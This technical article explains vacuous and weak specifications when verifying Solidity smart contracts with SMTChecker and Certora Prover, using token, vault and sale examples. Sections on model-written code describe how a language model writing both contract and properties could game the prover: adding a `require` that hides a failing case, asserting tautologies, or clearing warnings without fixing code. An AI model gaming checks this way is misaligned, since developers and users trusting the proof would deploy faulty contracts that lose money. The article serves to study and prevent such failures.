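# Vacuous and weak specifications in the formal verification of model-written Solidity with SMTChecker and Certora Prover

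## Solidity, the two provers and what a proof covers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as stated on every input, not only on the inputs someone tested. Programmers apply it to smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, because mistakes there are expensive. Two established tools are SMTChecker, which is built into the compiler for the Solidity language, and Certora Prover, made by the company Certora. Each looks for a mismatch between a contract and its specification, the full set of properties to check and assumptions to make. If the specification is empty or too weak, a faulty contract can pass even when the tool works correctly. That risk grows when a language model writes the contract, the properties or both.

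### Smart contracts and reverts

Ethereum's *Solidity Documentation* (2026) defines a contract as a collection of functions and stored data at an address on the Ethereum blockchain. The blockchain is a globally shared database that changes only through transactions, and anyone with an account can call a contract's functions by sending a transaction. A contract can implement a simple digital currency with just a table of balances, a function that creates coins and another that sends them.

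A contract's code is fixed once it is on the blockchain, so an error found after that can be exploited immediately but not patched. *Neuroforger* (Bartoletti and Lipparini, 2026) cites an estimate that attacks on contracts have caused more than $6 billion in losses, and reports that the vast majority of those losses came from logical errors, where the code does not do what its programmers intended. Scanners for known bug patterns mostly miss these errors, because no pattern can describe what a particular programmer intended. Even a short contract can put a lot of money at risk. *SolCMC* (Alt, Blicha and colleagues) examined the contract that collects deposits for Ethereum's consensus system. It had fewer than 200 lines and held over 9.1 million ether, then worth tens of billions of dollars.

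Errors that the code itself detects do less harm, because Solidity can revert. A revert undoes every change made during the current call, including changes made by the calls inside it, and signals an error to the caller. If a payment fails halfway, the balances return to their previous values. Programmers can trigger a revert with `require` or `assert`. `require(condition)` is for conditions that may well fail, such as "only the creator of this currency may issue coins". `assert(condition)` is for conditions that should never fail whatever the caller does, so a failing `assert` means the contract has a bug. Both stop the call and roll it back at run time, but provers treat them very differently.

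### From code to formula

Certora's *Technology White Paper* (2022) reports that the company's prover has found a flaw in how some contracts transfer tokens. The contract below has that flaw. Its last function, `checkTransfer`, exists only to state a property, meaning one thing to prove about the contract.

```solidity
contract Token {
    mapping(address => uint) public balances;

    constructor() { balances[msg.sender] = 1000; }

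    function transfer(address to, uint amount) public {
        uint mine = balances[msg.sender];
        uint theirs = balances[to];
        balances[msg.sender] = mine - amount;
        balances[to] = theirs + amount;
    }

    function checkTransfer(address to, uint amount) public {
        uint start = balances[msg.sender];
        transfer(to, amount);
        assert(balances[msg.sender] <= start);
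    }
}
```

The constructor runs once, at deployment, and gives the deployer 1,000 tokens. `msg.sender` is the caller. The function `transfer` copies two balances, changes the copies and writes them back, which works as long as the two accounts differ. When an account sends tokens to itself, both writes go to the same entry and the second overwrites the first, so an account with 1,000 tokens that sends itself one ends up with 1,001. The property in `checkTransfer` is that a transfer never increases the sender's balance.

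A test would catch this only if its author had thought of a self-transfer. A prover leaves the inputs open and builds a formula that describes a violation. Write $s$ for the sender's balance at the start, $a$ for the amount and $s'$ for the sender's balance at the end:

$$a \le s \;\wedge\; s' = \begin{cases} s + a & \text{if the receiver is the sender} \\ s - a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \;\wedge\; s' > s$$

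The first part is there because Solidity reverts when a subtraction would go below zero. The middle part is the code, and the last part is the negated assertion. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the whole formula true. Here it can find $s = 1000$ and $a = 1$, with the sender as the receiver. Such a set of values is called a counterexample, and it shows the programmer how to break the property.

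Suppose the programmer repairs the code so that a self-transfer changes nothing. Then $s'$ can only be $s$ or $s - a$. Neither exceeds $s$, so no values satisfy the formula. A solver can establish this by reasoning about the formula as a whole, without trying the values one at a time. The prover then reports "proved", which means that no counterexample exists.

Both tools rely on solvers for a class of problems called satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. SMT extends a simpler problem, which has only true-or-false variables, to the integers and arrays that contracts need. Trying every combination of $n$ true-or-false variables takes $2^n$ steps, but Certora explains that modern solvers often settle formulas with thousands of them in seconds. No algorithm can decide every SMT problem, so a solver may run out of time without an answer.

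### The two tools

SMTChecker has been part of the Solidity compiler since 2019. Alt and colleagues call it SolCMC and give SMTChecker as its former name, but the compiler's documentation still uses the old name. It works on the Solidity source, so the property above is already in its notation. It treats each condition in a `require` as an assumption that limits which executions to consider, and each condition in an `assert` as a target to prove on all the remaining executions. It is off by default and checks nothing until the user chooses an engine. Its stronger engine starts from the constructor and allows any number of transactions in any order. An example in Ethereum's documentation is a robot that moves diagonally on a grid from (0, 0). SMTChecker proves that the sum of the robot's coordinates stays even after any number of moves. When a user adds the false claim that the robot can never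 reach (2, 4), SMTChecker produces a four-move route there.

Certora Prover takes the compiled bytecode, the low-level code that the blockchain actually runs, so its proofs do not depend on a correct compiler. The properties sit in a separate file in Certora's own language, CVL (Certora Verification Language). A CVL rule combines assumptions, calls to the contract and assertions. Here is the property about transfers again:

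```
methods {
    function balances(address) external returns (uint256) envfree;
}

rule senderNeverGains() {
    env e;
    address to;
    uint256 amount;

    uint256 start = balances(e.msg.sender);
    transfer(e, to, amount);
    assert balances(e.msg.sender) <= start;
}
```

The variable `e` stands for the circumstances of the call, including who makes it, and `envfree` marks a function whose result does not depend on them. The rule assigns no values to `e`, `to` or `amount`, so the prover considers every possible combination. According to Certora's documentation, it discards the combinations that fail a `require`, and the rule passes if all the remaining ones satisfy every `assert`. By default, the prover also leaves out executions in which the contract call reverts. RareSkills, a publisher of programming tutorials, shows that an author who wants to prove that a function reverts in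 some situation must include those executions by adding `@withrevert` to the call.

The starting points also differ, because a CVL rule like this one begins in an arbitrary contract state, which may be one that no series of transactions could reach. Bartoletti and Lipparini note that whoever writes the properties must therefore add assumptions that rule out impossible states; otherwise the prover reports violations that could never occur. So adding a `require` to remove a false alarm is routine, but it is also one of the easiest ways to damage a specification.

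### What neither tool compares

Take the faulty contract again and put one line at the top of `checkTransfer`:

```solidity
require(to != msg.sender);
```

If the programmer instead puts its CVL counterpart, `require to != e.msg.sender;`, before the call to `transfer` in the rule, the formula no longer includes the self-transfer branch. No counterexample remains, and the property now holds for the unchanged code. The bug is still there, and anyone can call `transfer` directly on the blockchain and create tokens from nothing, because the new line restricts only the proof. If the programmer had put the same check in `transfer` itself, the contract would have refused self-transfers. SMTChecker's notation uses `require` for both purposes, so a reader has to check where it appears to tell whether it restricts the contract or only the proof.

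The form of such an assumption doesn't show whether it is wrong. Certora's own tutorial has a rule that other people's transactions can only increase a user's balance. It rightly assumes that the sender and the user are different accounts, because users may spend their own money. Here, the same assumption hides the bug. Only somebody who knows what each property is for can tell the two cases apart.

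The property can also miss a bug when it makes no assumptions. If the last line of `transfer` is deleted, the sender's balance still falls but the receiver gets nothing. Every token sent is lost, yet both tools should report a pass because the sender never gains. The extreme case is a vacuous property, which passes without checking anything because no execution can satisfy its assumptions.

Both tools check code against a specification. They cannot check whether the specification matches what people wanted, because it is the only formal record of those wishes that they receive. In Ethereum's documentation, the compiler's developers tell users to check "whether the specification is what you wanted" and whether they missed any unintended effects of it. The same chapter describes the absence of warnings as an "undisputed mathematical proof of correctness", provided the tool and its solver are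 free of bugs. The two passages are consistent only if "correctness" means agreement with the specification, and a hurried reader will take it to mean more. Certora also concedes that errors in a specification can lead users to conclude wrongly that their contracts are sound. Security Alliance, which publishes security guides for blockchain projects, calls verification useless if the specification is wrong. That is about right for vacuous specifications but too sweeping for weak ones, since even the property about senders rules out the self-transfer bug as long as no assumption excludes self-transfers.

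A prover can also return a wrong verdict. Bartoletti and Lipparini describe a small bank contract and the property that a completed withdrawal leaves every other user's credit unchanged. This property is false, though it looks obvious, because paying out money can run the recipient's code, which can get a second account to make a deposit before the withdrawal finishes. SMTChecker returned "unknown" with one solver and "false" with another, while Certora Prover wrongly returned "true". The example illustrates a specification problem as much as a prover error. The second account paid for its credit, so nobody lost anything, and an author who saw the counterexample would probably change the property rather than the contract. A better prover would avoid the wrong verdict but would not tell the author which property to write.

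### When the verdict decides what to keep

An engineer who writes a contract and its properties by hand has some protection against vacuous and weak specifications. She knows what the contract is for, sees the counterexamples as they come, and may be suspicious of a property that passes at the first attempt. When a language model writes the contract, people tend to rely on the prover's verdict instead. In earlier experiments that Bartoletti and Lipparini report, OpenAI's GPT-5 was about 92 per cent accurate at judging whether contracts had given properties, which is impressive but doesn't guarantee that any single answer is correct. A proof is attractive because it does provide a guarantee, though only that the contract meets its specification.

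If a team accepts any contract that passes verification, it also accepts any faulty contract that the specification fails to rule out. This is a bigger problem when the team uses the specification to choose among many versions. Suppose a model produces a hundred versions of `transfer` and the team keeps those that satisfy the property about senders. A version that never credits the receiver passes along with the correct one, and the results don't distinguish between them. The more versions the team generates, the more likely it is that some will pass despite an error that no human programmer would have made.

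Training on the prover's verdict reinforces whatever passes. If a hollow contract is easier to write than a correct one and both pass, nothing in the reward favours the correct one. A model that also writes the properties can pass even more easily, by asserting something that is true of any contract or adding a `require` that excludes the case that would fail. This can happen without any intent to deceive.

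Even without selection or training, a model that writes both the contract and its specification can make the same mistake in each. Bartoletti and Lipparini stress that properties in ordinary language are ambiguous, and turning one into a formula means choosing one interpretation. If a model takes "users can send tokens" to mean only that the sender's balance goes down, it may write a `transfer` that doesn't credit the receiver and a property that doesn't check the receiver's balance. A prover will then correctly report that the code satisfies the property.

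## Vacuous, trivial and weak properties: the logic

Properties for SMTChecker and Certora Prover share one logical form: for every execution of the contract, if the assumptions hold, then the assertion holds. Let $C(e)$ mean that the code allows the execution $e$, $A(e)$ that $e$ meets the assumptions, and $P(e)$ that the assertion is true of it. The property is then

$$\forall e:\; C(e) \wedge A(e) \Rightarrow P(e)$$

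and a counterexample is an execution that makes $C \wedge A \wedge \neg P$ true. $C$ covers only calls that complete, because by default neither tool carries a reverted call on to a later assertion.

The search finds no counterexample when the contract is correct. It also finds none when $C \wedge A$ has no solution, because then no execution remains on which the assertion could be false. Such a property is vacuous and would pass with any assertion, even `assert(false)`. If $\neg P$ has no solution by itself, the assertion is tautological, meaning it is true whatever the contract does.

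A specification can be weak even if every property in it reaches its assertion and can fail, so weakness needs a different kind of definition. Let $[S]$ be the set of contracts that satisfy a specification $S$, and $I$ the set of contracts that its author would accept. $S$ is weak if none of its properties is vacuous or tautological but $[S]$ contains a contract outside $I$. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the same relation for programs with inputs and outputs. In that paper, a specification is sound if the user intends every behaviour it allows, and complete if it allows every behaviour the user intends. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) swaps the two terms, so a weak specification is unsound in the first paper's terms and incomplete in the second's.

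A specification can also err in the other direction and reject good contracts. People usually notice that mistake because the prover reports a violation and somebody investigates, but a weak specification triggers no such report.

### A vault with a missing line

The contract below is a vault that holds money for its customers. `balance` records how much each customer has in the vault, `total` records how much the vault holds for all of them, and `paid` records how much it has paid out so far.

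```solidity
contract Vault {
    mapping(address => uint) public balance;
    uint public total;
    uint public paid;

    function deposit() public payable {
        balance[msg.sender] += msg.value;
        total += msg.value;
    }

    function withdraw(uint a) public {
        require(a <= balance[msg.sender]);
        total -= a;
        paid += a;
        // (the line that sends the money goes here)
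    }
}
```

`withdraw` should also reduce the caller's balance, but it doesn't. A customer who deposits 100 in a vault that already holds 400 can therefore empty the vault by withdrawing 100 five times.

Write $b$, $t$ and $q$ for the caller's balance, the total and the amount paid before the call, and $b'$, $t'$ and $q'$ for the same quantities afterwards. For a completed withdrawal, $C$ is

$$a \le b \;\wedge\; a \le t \;\wedge\; t' = t - a \;\wedge\; q' = q + a \;\wedge\; b' = b$$

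The condition $a \le t$ comes from the subtraction from `total`, as in the token example. (Strictly, $q + a$ must also fit into 256 bits, which makes no difference here.) The missing line shows up at the end, as $b' = b$. These are four properties that an author might check, with the verdicts that follow from the formula:

| Property | Assumption | Assertion | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a > t$ | $b' = b - a$ | passes |
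| 2 | none | $b' \ge 0$ | passes |
| 3 | none | $t' = t - a$ | passes |
| 4 | none | $b' = b - a$ | fails |

Property 1 has the right assertion, but its assumption, meant to exclude calls that revert, has the inequality reversed. Every call with $a > t$ reverts, so $C \wedge A$ contains both $a \le t$ and $a > t$, which cannot both hold. A reader who looks only at the assertion would think somebody had checked the balance. A rule in Certora's tutorial chapter *Vacuity* has the same flaw. It assumes an amount larger than the user's balance, subtracts it, and passes even though its last line is `assert false`.

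Property 2 passes because `balance` holds unsigned integers, which cannot be negative. It would also pass for a vault that set every balance to zero or did nothing.

Property 3 correctly requires the total to fall by $a$, and the property would fail if somebody deleted `total -= a`. But $b'$ does not occur in it, so a pass is no evidence about the caller's balance. The property is useful as one among several, but a specification that contains only property 3 is weak.

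Only property 4 exposes the error. The solver can set $b = 100$, $t = 500$ and $a = 100$, which gives $b' = 100$, but the assertion requires 0. Once the programmer adds `balance[msg.sender] -= a;`, the last part of $C$ becomes $b' = b - a$ and the property passes for the reason its author intended.

### Turning a failure into a pass

Properties 1 and 4 differ only in the assumption, and that is enough to hide the bug. The general rule is simple to prove. Let $A'$ be a stronger assumption than $A$, so that $A' \Rightarrow A$, and let $P'$ be a weaker assertion than $P$, so that $P \Rightarrow P'$. If an execution violates the edited property, then

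$$C \wedge A' \wedge \neg P' \;\Rightarrow\; C \wedge A \wedge \neg P$$

so the same execution violates the original property too. An edit of this kind never creates a counterexample. It can only remove some, which means that it may turn a failure into a pass and can never turn a pass into a failure. (A tool may of course run out of time on one version and not on the other, but that is a limit of the solver.)

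Strengthening $A$ until it is false makes the property vacuous, and weakening $P$ until it is true makes the assertion tautological. Less extreme edits are harder to spot. Suppose we add the assumption $a = 0$ to property 4. The property now passes on the faulty vault, because withdrawing nothing should leave the balance unchanged. It isn't vacuous, since `withdraw(0)` completes, and the assertion isn't tautological, since it failed before we added the assumption. The property also passes if we instead replace the assertion with $b' \le b$, which says that a withdrawal never increases the caller's balance and sounds sensible to prove.

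The verdict is the same whether the author edited the property or fixed the code, so a reviewer needs to see what changed between the failing run and the passing one.

### Vacuity in model checking

Engineers encountered this problem in model checking before smart contracts existed. Model checking automatically verifies hardware and software designs against formulas of temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". A typical formula requires an acknowledgment after every request. A design in which no request ever occurs satisfies this formula, and the engineer may not notice that the run never tested how the design responds to a request.

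Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM first formalized vacuity in 1997. A part $\psi$ of a formula $\varphi$ does not affect $\varphi$ in a design $M$ if replacing $\psi$ with any other formula leaves the verdict unchanged. Beer and colleagues call $\varphi$ vacuous in $M$ if $M$ satisfies $\varphi$ and $\varphi$ has such a part. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, credit them with an efficient algorithm for a restricted class of properties, which Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi then extended to more expressive logics. Kupferman and Vardi also showed that for a single occurrence of $\psi$ it is enough to try the most demanding replacement, which is either "true" or "false" depending on the position of $\psi$ in the formula. Purandare and Somenzi describe a vacuous property as one that holds and would still hold if strengthened.

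For a property $A \Rightarrow P$ this gives two tests. The first replaces $P$ with "false", the strongest possible conclusion. If the property still passes, no execution meets the assumptions, which is the problem with property 1. The second replaces $A$ with "true" to show whether $P$ holds without the assumption.

This second test also flags harmless properties. Property 3 passes with or without the added assumption $a > 0$, so the version with the assumption is vacuous by the 1997 definition, even though its author only included an unnecessary condition.

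Researchers' views on how much a vacuous pass matters have changed. Beer and colleagues wrote that about a fifth of formulas passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that this always pointed to a real problem. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite later studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuity as a problem, and they worry that users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. In *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification*, Tomb and Joshi (2025) examined four bodies of code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Three contained deliberate proofs by contradiction, in which the programmer wants the assumptions to contradict each other.

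Smart contract tools mostly avoid these false alarms by using "vacuous" more narrowly. Certora calls a rule vacuous only if no path through it satisfies its requirements, and such a rule is almost always a mistake.

### What one more query can settle

Replacing a property's assertion with "false" and running the solver again tests the property for vacuity in this narrow sense. The query $C \wedge A \wedge \neg P$ becomes $C \wedge A$. Any solution to the new query is an execution that reaches the assertion, and if there is no solution, the property is vacuous.

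The code has to stay in the query because the contradiction may lie between the assumptions and the code, as it does in property 1. The contradiction can be harder to see than it is there. Tomb and Joshi give an example in Dafny of a search function whose contract requires it to return an index strictly between two bounds. The contract looks reasonable, but it cannot be met when the bounds are adjacent whole numbers. A caller passes the bounds 0 and 1, and Dafny then proves that a search for 47 in the list 42, 43 has found 45. By default it raised no warning.

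The test for a tautological assertion drops the code and the assumptions and checks whether $\neg P$ has a solution. For property 2, a solution would be an unsigned integer below zero. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes automatic versions of both tests, although its tautology check keeps the bodies of any contract functions the assertion uses.

Both queries contain only formulas that the solver already has, so they are easy to automate. But each rules out only an extreme case. A single execution, such as a call to `withdraw(0)`, is enough to show that a property is not vacuous. Certora warns in *Checking Specifications* that its vacuity check is a poor measure of how much a specification covers.

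A more ambitious test looks for parts of the code that the proof did not need. Chockler, Kupferman and colleagues observe in *A Practical Approach to Coverage in Model Checking* that a successful proof leaves open how complete the specification is. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (2006) compares coverage checks with vacuity checks. Both look for changes that leave the verdict the same, but a vacuity check changes the specification and a coverage check changes the system. Tomb and Joshi get the same kind of information with less computation. When a solver finds that a formula has no solution, it can also list a set of facts that suffices to show this, and the proof did not need any line of code outside the list. In one of their examples, a binary search would still pass no matter how its return statements were changed.

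On the vault, this works up to a point. With property 3 as the whole specification, the proof uses neither the `require` line nor `paid += a`, and a coverage check would flag both. Suppose the author then adds two true properties: `paid` rises by $a$, and an attempt to withdraw more than one's balance reverts. Deleting any line of `withdraw` shown above would now make a property fail. No property is vacuous and no assertion is tautological, but customers can still empty the vault. The coverage check misses the error because it can only flag lines that are in the code, and the error is a missing line.

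### Weakness depends on what the author wanted

Could a cleverer query find the weakness? Suppose two authors have the faulty vault and the three properties just described. Yusuf wants an ordinary vault, in which a withdrawal reduces the customer's balance. Xenia runs a mutual aid fund, where `balance` records a member's total contributions and the only rule is that nobody may take out more than that amount in a single withdrawal. The three properties state everything she wants.

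Xenia's specification is not weak, since she would accept every contract that satisfies it. Yusuf's is weak, because it admits a vault that he would reject. Their code and properties are identical, so any procedure that receives only the code and properties must give both authors the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. More computing power would not help, because the definition of weakness includes the set $I$, which is missing from the formula.

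Property 4 would not settle the matter either, because it reveals a bug for Yusuf but misstates how Xenia's fund should work.

Researchers who use language models to write specifications have come to the same conclusion. Dai and colleagues note that a solver can check whether two formulas are equivalent but not whether a formula matches the user's intention, which only the user knows. Lahiri writes that specifications have no oracle other than the user. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) treats this as inherent in the problem rather than a design choice, and concludes that the user must read and confirm the specification.

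An automatic method can bring in more evidence about the intention. Lahiri recommends examples of inputs paired with their correct outputs. A good specification should accept each pair and reject it if the output is changed. This does find weak specifications, but the information comes from whoever chose the examples and covers only those examples.

Asking a model for many specifications and keeping the most common one can select a weak specification. Dai and colleagues describe a task in which a program must return the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. One frequent wrong specification accepted the correct answer but also allowed −1 when such a position existed. The model produced that version in eight of 30 attempts and the correct one in five, so a vote would have chosen the weak specification, which accepts a program that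 misses a drop between the first two numbers.

### Would a complete specification solve this?

An obvious reply is that the vault's author should have specified everything. If a specification is weak because it leaves too much open, one that leaves nothing open cannot be weak.

A solver can test whether a specification leaves anything open by looking for two different outcomes of the same call that both satisfy it. For the three properties above, it would quickly find that a withdrawal of 100 from a balance of 100 may leave the customer with either 0 or 100. An author who sees both outcomes will probably notice what is missing. Complete specifications do exist in practice. Lahiri puts them at the far end of a spectrum that runs from simple tests to specialised languages from which tools generate correct code automatically.

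But "complete" has two meanings here, and the reply depends on mixing them up. A specification may be complete in the sense that it fixes every outcome. The following one does so for the three quantities in the vault:

$$b' = b \;\wedge\; t' = t - a \;\wedge\; q' = q + a$$

It leaves nothing open about them, and the faulty vault satisfies it. A model that reads the faulty code and describes its effects one by one would write exactly this. It is a restating property, which repeats the contract's formula along with the error. The reply works only under the other meaning, in which a specification is complete if it rejects every contract that the author would reject. Such a specification would solve the problem, but nobody can establish that a specification is complete in this sense without knowing $I$.

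People are not good at recognising it either. Lahiri cites a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that returns the common elements of two lists. The specification required the result to contain no duplicates and only elements that occur in both lists. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", although a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Adding detail also makes a specification harder to review. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a trade-off between how abstract a specification is and how closely it describes the system. A full specification of `withdraw` would cover the caller's balance, everyone else's balance, both totals and the exact conditions under which the call reverts, which would make it longer than the function. A person who has to confirm it might as well read the code, and is about as likely to miss something in the specification as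 in the code.

A short property that comes from the purpose of the contract can do better. Customers of an ordinary vault want it to hold what it owes them:

$$\texttt{total} = \sum_{u} \texttt{balance}[u]$$

This is an invariant, a property meant to hold in every reachable state. It holds at deployment, when both sides are zero, and `deposit` adds the same amount to each. The faulty `withdraw` lowers only the left side, so the invariant fails as soon as anyone withdraws money, even though the author never specified what a withdrawal does. The invariant is still weak by itself, because a vault that took each withdrawal out of another customer's balance would satisfy it. Property 4 is needed to rule out that vault.

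## SMTChecker: when no warning means little

SMTChecker reports its results as compiler warnings. An assertion's line gets no warning if SMTChecker proves the assertion, if no execution can reach it, or if the compiler never checked it. A user who looks only for warnings can't tell these cases apart.

### The two engines

The stronger of SMTChecker's two engines is CHC, short for constrained Horn clauses, which are if-then rules about the states that a contract can reach. Alt and colleagues describe the full encoding. In a simplified version, let $s$ stand for the values of the contract's stored variables:

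$$\mathrm{Deploy}(s) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Reach}(s)$$

$$\mathrm{Reach}(s) \wedge f(s, s', e) \wedge e = 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{Reach}(s')$$

$$\mathrm{Reach}(s) \wedge f(s, s', e) \wedge e > 0 \Rightarrow \mathrm{Error}(e)$$

In words, every state the constructor can produce is reachable. If a call to the function $f$ can take a reachable state $s$ to $s'$ without an error, then $s'$ is reachable too. If the call can fail a check, the corresponding error is possible. Every function that outsiders can call has its own version of these last two rules. A call that reverts adds no new state. Each condition to check is a verification target with its own number $e$, and zero means nothing failed.

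The solver then tries to derive an error from the rules. If it succeeds, the chain of calls that leads to the error is a counterexample. To prove that no error is possible, it looks for a property of the contract's state that holds after the constructor, that every function preserves, and that rules the error out. For the robot in the compiler's documentation, "the sum of the coordinates is even" is such a property, because each diagonal move changes the sum by −2, 0 or 2, so the sum stays even after any number of moves.

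BMC, the bounded model checker, analyzes one function at a time and ignores the contract's history. In the robot example, it would allow the robot to start at (0, 1), where the sum is odd, and report a violation that can never occur. BMC is computationally lighter than CHC and good at finding small local bugs. When both engines are on, CHC runs first. In the Solidity 0.8.11 source code, the compiler then passes BMC a list of the targets that CHC has already proved or refuted, and BMC checks the rest.

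### Why silence counts as a proof

According to the Solidity documentation's chapter *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, SMTChecker warns that a failure "happens here" when it has found a violation, and that a failure "might happen here" when the solver gives up. The developers chose to report these undecided cases so that users can take a target with no warning as proved safe.

This reasoning assumes that the run included the target and that a warning about an undecided target would be visible. Either assumption can fail, and even when both hold, the proof may be vacuous.

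### Assertions that no execution reaches

The shop below should charge a fee of 2 per cent, but it charges twice the price. The author wants to check prices between 100 and 1,000 and gets both comparisons the wrong way round:

```solidity
contract Shop {
    function fee(uint price) public pure returns (uint) {
        return price * 2;          // should be price / 50
    }

    function checkFee(uint price) public pure {
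        require(price > 1000);
        require(price < 100);
        assert(fee(price) <= price);
    }
}
```

No price is both above 1,000 and below 100, so every call to `checkFee` reverts before the assertion. CHC therefore correctly proves that the assertion never fails. If the comparisons were the right way round, CHC would find a counterexample at any price in the range.

In the next contract, no single line is wrong. A sale should stop at 1,000 items, and the author wants to check the number sold once the sale has closed:

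```solidity
contract Sale {
    uint constant CAP = 1000;
    uint public sold;
    bool public closed;

    function buy(uint n) public { sold += n; }

    function checkCap() public view {
        require(closed);
        assert(sold <= CAP);
    }
}
```

`buy` has no limit, so customers can buy 5,000 items. But `closed` starts as false and no function sets it, so CHC can infer that it is always false and use that to prove the assertion.

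BMC, the weaker engine, would do better here on its own. It ignores the contract's history, so it allows `closed` to be true and should report a violation with 1,001 items sold. That counterexample can't occur in this contract, but it would lead the author to the missing limit. With both engines on, the author never sees it because CHC has already proved the assertion.

An assumption in a constructor can do more damage. Suppose the author writes a separate contract for the properties and wants to look only at sales that have started:

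```solidity
contract SaleProperties is Sale {
    constructor() { require(sold > 0); }

    function checkCapAlways() public view {
        assert(sold <= CAP);
    }
}
```

`sold` is zero at deployment, so the constructor always reverts. The contract then has no reachable states, so CHC can prove every assertion in it, including `assert(false)`.

### Checks that never ran

SMTChecker's default engine is "none", so a project that compiles without warnings may never have used the tool. Choosing an incompatible solver can also leave the code unchecked. An older edition of Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification* gives the example of running CHC with cvc4, where the tool does nothing because only BMC can use that solver.

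A run can also leave out some of the targets. This function fails when there are no players:

```solidity
function share(uint pot, uint players) public pure returns (uint) {
    return pot / players;
}
```

SMTChecker checks for division by zero by default, but not if the settings list only `assert` as a target. For Solidity 0.8.7 and later, the defaults leave out arithmetic overflow and underflow. This is reasonable because the language now reverts on overflow unless the programmer turns this off, but a revert can still lock people out of a function they need.

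SMTChecker can also leave out contracts. A guide from the Ethereum Foundation (2021) for Dapptools, a toolkit for contract developers, recommends putting the assertions in a separate contract that inherits from the main one and naming the separate contract in the settings. If a user names the main contract instead, SMTChecker doesn't check those assertions. A misspelt name produces a warning in version 0.8.11 but doesn't stop the compiler, so a script that looks only for errors will continue.

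By default, SMTChecker also skips abstract contracts, which nobody can deploy by themselves because they are meant as a base for others:

```solidity
abstract contract Pricing {
    uint public price = 5;

    function check() public view { assert(price == 0); }
}
```

The assertion is plainly false, but no warning appears unless the run includes a deployable contract that inherits from `Pricing`.

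The compiler's maintainers have had the same problem. When matheusaaguiar (2025) proposed a change to the compiler's tests, a reviewer noticed that some command-line tests for particular targets had empty output. The reviewer wrote that this meant "we're not actually testing that the things works".

### Checks that ended without an answer

A solver can also fail to decide a target. By default, it stops at a fixed resource limit, roughly a few seconds for each query. The assertion below is false, but a counterexample requires the solver to factor a 20-digit number:

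```solidity
function checkCode(uint32 x, uint32 y) public pure {
    require(x > 1 && y > 1);
    assert(uint(x) * y != 18446743979220271189);
}
```

The assertion fails when $x$ is 4294967291 and $y$ is 4294967279. If the solver stops before finding these values, the compiler by default prints a single warning for the whole run, with the number of targets it couldn't prove, rather than one at the assertion. The option `--model-checker-show-unproved` lists the unproved targets individually.

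SMTChecker does report unproved targets, but only as a single count that is easy to miss in a long build log. A script that looks for a warning at each assertion would record `checkCode` as a pass. Such a script should treat any unproved target as a failure.

### False alarms have a different cause

SMTChecker can't model everything in Solidity exactly. Where it lacks an exact model, it allows more behaviour than the code has. Blocks of assembly, the low-level instructions that programmers can embed in Solidity, are one example:

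```solidity
function two() public pure returns (uint r) {
    assembly { r := 2 }
    assert(r == 2);
}
```

The assertion is true, but SMTChecker will report a violation if it lets `r` take any value. Similarly, it assumes by default that a call to another contract can do anything, including call back into the first contract, because the code at that address after deployment may differ from the code available at compile time.

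Let $C$ describe the executions that the code allows and $C^{+}$ the larger set that the tool considers. Then $C \Rightarrow C^{+}$, and for a property with assumptions $A$ and assertion $P$,

$$C \wedge A \wedge \neg P \;\Rightarrow\; C^{+} \wedge A \wedge \neg P$$

Any real violation is also a violation in the tool's model. The model's extra behaviour can cause false alarms, but it can't hide a bug. An added `require` removes executions and may exclude the ones that violate the property.

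One option breaks this pattern. A user can tell SMTChecker to trust that each external address holds the contract named in the code. The tool then keeps a separate copy of the stored data for every contract type, which goes wrong if the code treats one address as two types. In Solidity's example, contracts `D` and `E` have the same functions:

```solidity
address d = address(new D(42));
E(d).setX(1024);
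assert(D(d).x() == 42);
```

On the blockchain, the second line changes the stored value to 1024 and the assertion fails, but it passes in trusted mode, which is off by default. The developers call this result unsound and advise users to refer to each address by the same type throughout.

### The double role of `require`

As the token example showed, a `require` in a deployed function also blocks real calls, while one in a checking function restricts only the proof.

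In the documentation's overflow example, a contract stores two numbers, `x` and `y`, which nobody can change after deployment, and returns their sum. With the overflow target on, SMTChecker warns that the sum may be too large for 256 bits. The developers then add a `require` for each number, so that the function reverts unless both are below the largest 128-bit value.

The warning disappears, but the contract now behaves differently. The original function returned the correct sum for $x = 2^{200}$ and $y = 1$, while the new one always reverts on these inputs. That may be an acceptable restriction. If it isn't, a test with large numbers will fail, as will the first real call that uses them.

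Now suppose somebody gets rid of a warning about the sale by rewriting its check:

```solidity
function checkCap() public view {
    require(sold <= CAP);
    assert(sold <= CAP);
}
```

This passes for any version of `buy`, because the assumption repeats the assertion. The property isn't vacuous, since a new sale with nothing sold reaches the assertion, and the assertion isn't tautological, since `sold` can exceed 1,000. Customers never call `checkCap`, so the edit doesn't affect them, and the tests of `buy` give the same results as before. A language model told to clear the warnings could make this edit without changing the code that handles sales.

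Tests could help if they also called the checking functions. A successful call proves that a check's assumptions can hold, whereas the earlier `checkCap`, with `require(closed)`, would revert every time. The version above would succeed on a new contract, though, so a person still has to review it. The Ethereum Foundation's advice to keep properties in a separate contract makes that review easier, because every `require` there restricts only the proof.

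In the older edition, Solidity's developers suggest that users who are sure a warning is a false alarm can add `require` statements with more information to help the solver. This works when the added fact holds in every execution, because the assumption then excludes no executions. If the user is wrong, the warning still goes away, and nothing in the new run reveals the mistake.

Writing the fact as an `assert` first is safer. If SMTChecker proves it, later assertions can rely on it, because execution doesn't continue past a failed `assert`. If SMTChecker can't prove it, the fact isn't silently assumed. The solver can't prove some facts, such as those that depend on another contract's code. A `require` may then be the only option, and its author should write down why the fact holds.

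Users may soon need such workarounds more often. Solidity (2025) announced that version 0.9.0 will remove `transfer`, a built-in function for sending ether that lets the recipient run very little code, and recommended the more general `call` instead. The reviewer who found the empty tests also noticed that SMTChecker could no longer prove the same balance properties after a switch to `call`.

### Exposing an empty pass

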